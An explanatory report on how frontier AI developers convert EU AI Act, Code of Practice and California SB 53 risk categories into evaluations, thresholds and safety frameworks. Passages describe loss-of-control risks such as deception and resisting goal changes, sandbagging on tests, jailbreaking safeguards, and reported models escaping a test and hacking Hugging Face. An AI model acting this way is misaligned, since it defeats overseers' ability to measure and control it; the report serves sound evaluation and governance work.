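# How frontier AI developers turn broad legal risk categories into concrete evaluations

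## What do the rules ask developers to assess, and what do they leave open?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) require them to assess the large-scale harm their models could do. Both laws describe this harm in broad terms. The EU's list includes negative effects on "fundamental rights" and on "the society as a whole", and neither law specifies a test for any of the harms it lists. A developer assessing a risk to public security therefore has to decide which questions or tasks to give the model, how to score the results, and which score would be bad enough to stop a release.

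A structured test of this kind is called a model evaluation. Some evaluations are sets of exam-style questions. In others, the model works through a practical task, such as breaking into a mock computer network. Testers may also try to provoke the model into misbehaving (red-teaming), or compare how well people do a job with and without its help (a human uplift study).

Most information about these tests comes from three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which risks a company assesses, where its thresholds are and what it will do when a model reaches one. A threshold is a point, chosen before testing, at which a model is considered to have become more dangerous. A model card, or system card, is published with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A Model Report is confidential and more detailed. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send one to the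 AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those "with systemic risk". *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider brings it to market. Such a model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also decide to place other models in this class.

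Article 3(65) sets three requirements for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that build on the model. The first requirement is the hardest to meet. A biased hiring tool can do serious damage, but a company could build one on a model far behind the frontier, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

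*Article 55* of the Act, published on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's reference site, requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The article does not specify the protocols or tools. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds little more than the timing. Lawmakers wanted the necessary evaluations done above all before a model first goes on the market, with internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

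### The Code's two lists

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Independent experts drafted it, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code's opening objectives, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition).

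Only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code deals with systemic risk. Its chairs wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 providers. They feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the 10^25 mark and urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

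Appendix 1 of the chapter contains two lists of risks. Appendix 1.1 repeats the Act's five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives many examples, which signatories must draw on when they look for risks. These include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure, public mental health, the environment, economic security and non-human welfare. They also include concentration of power and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. The examples also cover illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, explicitly including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

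The drafters neither defined these examples nor sorted them under the five types. "Concentration of power" could refer to one company's hold on a market or to a small group using AI to take over a government, and the two would need different tests.

Appendix 1.4 is shorter and much more definite. It lists four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain a weapon, or by increasing the damage they could do with it.
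- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the discovery of software flaws.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

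Each entry names both a harm and a route to it, which helps test designers decide what to measure. For example, a tester can give a model faulty software and count the flaws it finds. There is no similarly obvious test for harm to "society as a whole".

The open categories are the risks that fall within the five types but outside the four specified risks. The open and specified risks overlap. Under the Code's description, the capabilities behind harmful manipulation "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights", so a manipulation test also covers part of two open categories. The four specified risks also cover less than lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the Act. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The drafting chairs mention "difficult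 trade-offs" across several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

### How a risk enters the assessment

Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to include the four specified risks in its assessment. For the open categories, each signatory identifies the risks itself. It first lists risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic, taking into account past incidents, what it knows about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, decides which are systemic risks from this model, and adds only those to its assessment.

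Appendix 1.2 gives the criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic. Three "essential characteristics" restate Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale. Six "contributing characteristics" make a risk more likely to count as systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, moves fast, can set off other risks, has effects that are hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The appendix does not weight these six or set a minimum.

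The harm from intimate images spreads quickly, victims can rarely undo it, and a single user can inflict it, so it has several of the contributing characteristics. But small, freely available image generators can make such pictures too, so a developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. Another developer might answer that a model with hundreds of millions of users carries the harm much further. Appendix 1.3 gives this view some support, because it includes the number of end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk. I think the wording favors the first developer, because reach affects how large the impact is, and specificity is a separate condition.

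 The first developer therefore has the stronger case on the text, whatever one thinks of the result.

Other parts of the chapter favour inclusion, though the signatory still makes the decision. Appendix 1.3 also lists discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk, along with capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and they call for good faith when there is doubt about Appendix 1.

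Any other risk that a signatory identifies as systemic gets the same analysis as the four specified risks. Under Commitment 3, the signatory must evaluate the model for each identified systemic risk, work out how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. A signatory therefore has to do this work for privacy only if it lists privacy as a systemic risk.

### When a risk counts as acceptable

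Measure 4.1, under which signatories explain in their safety frameworks how they will decide whether each identified risk is acceptable, again treats the two lists differently. Signatories normally use risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that call for particular safeguards. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, but may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company always has a further tier to monitor.

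Four specified risks always need measurable tiers: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a signatory may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria", but only if tiers do not suit the risk. A risk to public mental health, for example, might have tiers or a looser criterion, such as a written judgement by a panel of clinicians.

Summaries tend to omit this exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says acceptance criteria "must include quantifiable risk tiers", without an exception for the open categories. "Quantifiable" is also stronger than the Code's "measurable", which the glossary does not define.

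Whichever criteria a signatory uses, it must include a safety margin to allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements, and safeguards that fail. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

### The missing numbers

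The chapter sets no compulsory benchmark, metric, pass mark or maximum probability of harm. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and gives examples of methods, from question sets to simulations, but does not match any of them to a particular risk. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity but allows the estimate to be expressed in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Its example of a quantitative estimate uses placeholders instead of figures, pairing "X-Y%" with "X-Y EUR damage".

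Elsewhere in the chapter, the numbers that concern evaluations are about procedure, so an official could check them all without learning how dangerous a model is. Twenty business days is enough time for most evaluations, three years of relevant work can qualify someone to join an evaluation team, and a Model Report needs at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

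The rules are stricter about the quality of testing. Appendix 3 requires results that are accurate within the test setting, are a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and can be reproduced by other researchers. Testers must also make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability with tools, prompts or extra training, which is called elicitation. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. A company would breach these terms if it ran a half-hearted test and declared its model harmless. Setting a lenient threshold might not be a breach if the testing was excellent and the company can justify the threshold to the AI Office.

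There is a decent reason for leaving the numbers out. According to the recitals, finding the most effective ways to establish a model's safety "remains an evolving challenge", and a benchmark fixed in July 2025 could soon have become so easy that it no longer distinguished dangerous models from safe ones. But without set numbers, two signatories can choose different thresholds for the same risk and both comply.

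### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks. The signatory must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and, where a comparison makes sense, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also give its risk estimates and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one at once.

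For the open categories, the company must also describe how it looked for risks of the five types and justify its account of the systemic risks it found. Measure 7.3 does not expressly require the company to give a reason for dropping each risk it considered and then dropped.

The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and need only describe the results at a high level. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Outsiders therefore depend on safety frameworks and model cards. If a model card reports no test for discrimination,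 for example, the company may have run none, or may have reported one only to the AI Office.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including all six of those companies and Anthropic. The Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories, because it applies only to the few providers whose models are in the systemic-risk class.

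xAI signed only that chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it because it says the Code restricts innovation. No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory. Providers that do not follow the Code are still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

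### California's narrower definition

SB 53 covers less ground and marks its edges more sharply. The statute, in the unofficial copy that forms AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns only "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

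- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Three of the EU's specified risks have a rough counterpart here, though the match is loose for cyberattacks. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in is exercising oversight, so the second item does not obviously cover that case, while the EU's cyber offence risk clearly does. Harmful manipulation has no entry of its own, and neither do discrimination, privacy, mental health or elections. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across thousands of small cases. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

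The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code doesn't quantify either. California's law sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". It also leaves the testing to the companies. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, must publish a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds. The company must then comply with that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so.

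SB 53 has stricter publication requirements than the Code. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. It may redact them only on listed grounds, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. It may include the summaries in a model card, so a single public document can meet the summary requirements of both the California law and the Code.

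The law may change. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it after the company's own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The statute also requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

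## How does a broad risk category become a test?

Both laws leave developers to work out how to get from a named risk to a test result that could stop a release. Developers who do this follow much the same steps. They start from the legal category, describe a scenario in which people are harmed, and identify what a model would need to be able to do for that scenario to happen. They set a threshold for that ability and choose a safe task, called a proxy task, to stand in for the harmful act. Then they score the model on the task and decide what to do, leaving some room for error. Careful testing cannot make up for a poor choice in the early steps.

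### The steps and the judgements in them

A harm scenario describes who is involved, what they do with the model and who gets hurt. The Code, in Zacherl's edition, requires "appropriate" scenarios for every systemic risk a signatory has identified, but lets the signatory decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Companies can draw on past incidents, expert interviews or consultations with people the model might affect, but they can still overlook scenarios. For example, a company that considers only a lone beginner writing malware will not test how much faster a professional team works with the model.

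A developer decides which ability to test by identifying what currently prevents the scenario and asking whether a model could remove that obstacle. Google DeepMind maps the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' safety frameworks by the evaluation organisation METR. A developer who misidentifies the obstacle will test the wrong ability. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model cannot supply however well it knows the physics.

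Developers usually start by describing the threshold in a sentence. The second of OpenAI's three tiers for cyber offence covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Someone has to decide what "substantial" and "reasonably" mean before a test can show whether a model has reached the tier. The developer also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices who want to make biological weapons with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. A comparison with today's search engines and chatbots would make the same model look safer, because those tools already give some of the help.

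Developers also have to set the threshold before they see the scores. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, reports an average score of 0.92 for a system that writes up statistical results. The evaluators had set no minimum for the separate qualities they scored, so they did not approve the system for release. A minimum of 0.80 on every quality would have failed it on two of them, comparing methods and stating limitations. Someone choosing the rule after seeing the scores could have used the average and passed the system.

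Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital or grow a real pathogen, so they need a proxy, which can mislead in either direction. A simulated network with nobody guarding it is easier to break into than a real one, so success there may overstate the danger. But a simulation also has no careless employees, so failure there understates the danger if the model would get into a real network by tricking them.

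To score a test, developers must also decide how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work, who grades the results, and whether the best attempt or the average counts. A broken tool or a refusal to answer can look like a lack of ability, so under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find and fix such faults.

Finally, the developer compares the score with the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI has applied a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also describes this decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Experts need some freedom to discount misleading scores, but a company in a hurry can also use that freedom to dismiss inconvenient results.

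In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks contain capability thresholds and seven contain plans to draw out a model's full ability during tests. The two companies with thresholds but no such plans are xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models. METR also says both rely unusually heavily on numerical benchmarks, which is awkward because a weak test can keep a model's score below even a very precise threshold.

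### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest method. The model answers dozens to thousands of questions, and software, another model or a human expert grades the answers. Developers can repeat the test on every new version and compare the scores. But a question set mostly measures knowledge, and the model's training data may include the questions.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through the steps by itself. The result is better evidence of what the model can do, but it depends heavily on the tools and time the testers allow. Realistic tasks also take a long time to build.

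Expert red-teamers probe the model without a fixed list of questions, follow up on surprising answers and judge how much a malicious user could gain. They find problems that nobody thought to put in a question set, which is one reason the Code requires open-ended testing alongside structured tests. Their findings are hard to compare across models because another team might have tried different things.

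A human uplift study comes closest to answering the question regulators care about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition that compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Researchers often assign participants to the two groups at random, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. These studies need many participants and a lot of time. The volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, and the result applies to a model the company may replace within months.

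Separate tests check whether a model's safeguards hold when someone attacks them. Testers may try to talk the model out of its refusals (jailbreaking) or retrain it to remove them. Developers should therefore measure ability on a version with as few safeguards as possible, and test safeguards on the version they plan to release. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model only with its safeguards on can make it look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

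### A worked example with invented numbers

This example from cyber offence uses an invented scenario and figures. A criminal group with little technical skill wants to break into regional hospitals and hold their data to ransom. It can buy stolen passwords, but it has nobody who can use one employee's account to take control of the whole network. The developer should therefore test the model's ability to carry out that middle part of the attack.

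The developer decides that a model reaches the risk tier if it can take over a typical hospital network, starting from one account and without expert help, in at least 10% of attempts. As a safety margin, the developer will release the model without extra safeguards only if it is 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Engineers then build 60 simulated hospital networks with different software and layouts. The model gets one attempt at each and fails every time.

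Sixty failures do not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of failing one attempt is 1 − *p*, and the chance of failing 60 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^60. The developer wants the value of *p* at which 60 straight failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Over 60 independent attempts, any true success rate above about 4.9% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as roughly 3/*n* after *n* independent attempts without a success, which here gives 3/60, or 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

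The model has only just met the condition, since 58 attempts without a success would have left the limit slightly above 5%. One success in 60 attempts would have raised the limit to about 7.7%, even though the observed rate would have been under 2%. The developer would then have had to add safeguards or run more attempts under rules it had fixed in advance. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

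Whether 5% is low enough is a separate judgement. A gang with a true success rate of 4.9% per hospital would get into at least one of 20 hospitals about 63% of the time. The threshold should reflect how often attackers can try, and in this example it doesn't.

### Three ways to void the result

The calculation accounts only for chance variation in a limited number of attempts. Other errors can make the conclusion worthless even when the arithmetic is correct.

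Weak elicitation is the most obvious problem. The 4.9% limit applies to the model with the tools, prompts and time it had. Suppose a second team gives it better hacking software and a day for each network instead of an hour, and it takes over nine of the 60 networks, or 15%. That is well above the threshold, and real criminals could use the better setup too. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

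The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Suppose the engineers had built only 12 networks and given the model five attempts at each. Attempts on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. If all five always had the same outcome, the developer would have only 12 independent results, and the upper limit would be 22%. Even 10,000 different networks would be unrepresentative if they all ran up-to-date software while many real hospitals did not. The Code suggests that signatories document how the test setting differs from the real one.

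The third problem is that a model may recognise the test and do worse on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. The Code's glossary gives this as an example of deception. If a model does this, 60 failures are no evidence of what it would do for a criminal. More attempts in the same setting do not help, because sandbagging would affect them too. Testers can instead check the records of the model's work for signs of sandbagging, make the setting more realistic, or train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply.

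### Why a low score proves more than a high one

In OpenAI's framework, a model "passes" a test when it succeeds at the dangerous task. This causes confusion because most people take passing a safety test to mean that the model is safe.

A low score can rule out a danger when the task is a necessary part of the harm or is clearly easier than causing it. For example, a model that cannot take over an unguarded simulated network is unlikely to take over a guarded real one. A high score proves much less, because a model that succeeds in the simulation might still fail on a real network once a security team notices it. OpenAI likewise writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that success on them does not establish that it has.

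The inference also holds only if there is no other route to the harm. A model that cannot take over a network by technical means might still write emails that persuade hospital staff to hand over an administrator's password. The developer has to test that route as well, or explain why it adds little risk.

Because of this asymmetry, it makes sense for a developer to run cheap automated tests first and stop if the scores are low. If the scores are high, the developer can pay for stronger evidence, such as an uplift study, or assume that the model has reached the tier and apply the safeguards. As models improve, fewer cheap tests can show that a model is below the tier. The case for release then depends increasingly on the safeguards, and testing them matters more than measuring the model's ability again.

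### Where freedom of expression stalls

The Code lists freedom of expression as an example but doesn't define it, and a developer applying the same steps to it has trouble choosing a scenario because several very different ones fit. A chatbot might refuse to discuss lawful political views. A government might use a model to find and delete its critics' posts. Automated accounts might crowd people out of a public debate. Millions of people might get their news from a model that always leaves out the same facts.

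These scenarios need different tests, and a change that improves the result on one test could worsen the result on another. For example, stricter filters on a chatbot may reduce hateful content, which the Code also lists, but increase refusals of lawful speech.

The next step, naming the ability, is also difficult. Refusing to discuss politics takes no advanced capability, and a weaker model might do it more often. Deleting critics' posts requires a system that can classify text, which hardly takes a frontier model. The category is therefore hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

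Suppose the developer continues with the chatbot scenario, writes 1,000 lawful political questions and finds that the model refuses 30 of them (these numbers are also invented). That is a refusal rate of 3%, but there is no agreed baseline to compare it with. The developer could use an earlier model, a search engine or a newspaper's letters editor. There is also no agreed unit of harm. A cyberattack has victims and repair bills to count, but nobody has settled how to add up refused answers, or how many of them amount to a serious loss of free expression.

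In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish evaluations of the model itself, which developers can run before release, from evaluations of its effects on people and society, which depend on how people use it. Developers can measure the refusal rate before release, but no test at that stage can directly observe whether citizens speak less freely. The seven model-level topics that Reuel and colleagues track include bias, privacy and sensitive content, but not freedom of expression.

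A developer could still choose one scenario and a defensible limit. For example, it might require that refusal rates for left-wing and right-wing questions differ by no more than two percentage points. That would be a proper test of one narrow harm. But other companies could choose different harms and limits, and a regulator would then have trouble comparing the results.

### Four grades of treatment

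The hospital test ended in a decision, and the refusal test ended in a number. Other risks get no test at all. Going by what developers publish, their treatment of a risk falls into one of four grades:

- **Threshold-linked test:** the developer compares the result with a threshold, and the result can change the decision to release.
- **Test without a threshold:** the developer publishes a score but ties no stated consequence to it.
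- **Monitoring only:** the developer relies on usage rules and on watching what happens after release, and reports no test before it.
- **Mention only:** a document names the risk and reports neither a test nor specific monitoring.

A lower grade doesn't always mean the developer neglected the risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand, and an influence campaign run through hundreds of accounts may be visible only once the model is in use. The top grade also doesn't guarantee a good test, because a developer can link a weak test to a threshold. Six details help a reader tell a real test from boilerplate.

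| Detail | What a real test report contains | What boilerplate offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Number of tasks and attempts, with a margin of error | A claim of extensive testing |
| Baseline | Scores of experts, novices or older models on the same tasks | A score by itself |
| Elicitation | Model version, tools, prompts and time allowed | No account of the setup |
| Threshold | A level fixed before the test | A verdict reached after the results |
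| Consequence | What the company will do if the model crosses the threshold | A promise of appropriate measures |
| Outside evaluator | A name, the access given and the right to publish | Thanks to unnamed partners |

The Code requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator. "Independent" means that the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Much still depends on the terms of the work, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven matters to agree beforehand, including which systems the evaluators may examine, how long they have and how they can publish. The paper allows redactions that protect sensitive information, but not those that hide a finding only because it is unfavourable to the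 developer.

### What reporting standards and indices have found

McCaslin and colleagues turned most of these details into a checklist called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological risk. They cover the number of questions, the model version, the elicitation, the uncertainty of the scores, the human baseline, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, among other details. Where a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement. A STREAM score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can score highly if it is well described.

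*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met wholly or partly by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level.

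The gaps change what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed progress but not how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. If a model has to score below experts for a danger to be ruled out, these tests could no longer rule it out, and readers could not have learned this from the published chart.

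OpenAI's card had a different problem, which was that an easier test format probably hid o3's improvement over the older o1. Both models scored 59% on a version of a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version that it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommendation after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it at the time.

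Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not publish any of them, so outsiders could not tell whether the set tested recall or planning. Scores on so few questions are also imprecise. By the usual formula, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points in either direction.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies in less depth. Its December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. Much of the fall may be due to harder indicators, since 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's summary page, *The Foundation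 Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

The individual indicators are more informative than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Seven companies disclosed risk thresholds, five named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about abilities than risks because good ability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

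Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But the index provides little evidence about the Code's effect, because it covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, two months before the Commission published the Code.

Neither STREAM nor the index can show that a company ran no test. The index credits four companies with publishing risk results at release. Google is not one of them, but Reed and colleagues graded chemical and biological results that Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company may also run a test and never publish the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, therefore includes questions about whether developers tested earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the published scores come from the version they released. It also suggests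 cryptographic commitments, with which a company could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan before testing begins and keep the plan itself secret. If the company later showed the plan to a regulator, the regulator could use the fingerprint to detect any change made after the results came in.

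## How have developers written the legal categories into their safety frameworks?

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a voluntary safety framework well before any law required one, and each has since written a second framework for regulators. Google DeepMind and Meta have each kept a single framework and revised it. In both cases, developers use the framework to turn the law's wording into a list of risks, and they set thresholds only for risks on the list.

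### What a second document adds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said then that it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice.

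The first version of Anthropic's compliance framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, which is roughly the list in California's SB 53. Anthropic had added harmful manipulation by March 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is the likely reason for the addition, since it includes harmful manipulation and SB 53 does not.

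Anthropic left persuasive AI out of the May 2025 version of its RSP, calling it "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments" (quoted in an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute). The April 2026 version still has no threshold for manipulation, and it has none for cyber offence either. Anthropic's compliance framework, its legal document, goes further than the voluntary RSP on these two risks, with two tiers for each.

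The RSP goes further on other matters, committing Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. The policy also reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence.

The second version of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological risks and long-range autonomy are research categories, which OpenAI is still studying. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, which names all four of the Code's specified risks. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to particular legal duties.

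The Frontier Governance Framework is the framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish. Under the Code, it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which signatories must supply to the AI Office. A risk missing from the public text could therefore appear in the confidential one.

The new document also commits OpenAI to some procedures that outsiders can check. The company will reassess the framework at least once a year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether the Model Report needs updating. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. But the framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outside users, and Anthropic's compliance framework has a similar limit.

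OpenAI explains the split by saying that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The split may also be meant to limit liability. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own published framework, so a company can reduce its exposure by putting its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

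Voluntary promises are also easier to withdraw. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. Two months later it released version 3 of the RSP, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised for replacing a pledge to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic made the change openly, but it shows how little SB 53 protects promises that a company makes only in its voluntary policy.

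### Deaths and dollars in OpenAI's definition

In the introduction to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI uses "systemic" risks to mean both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the AI Act. Read literally, this covers everything in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The working definition, a page later, has a different emphasis. It "includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI's example is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Most of this wording comes from SB 53, although OpenAI leaves out the statute's reference to serious injuries. The definition includes none of the AI Act's five types of harm.

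OpenAI doesn't define "severe harm" further in this document. In the Preparedness Framework, the phrase means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document therefore sets a much lower threshold, but it still measures harm in lives and money.

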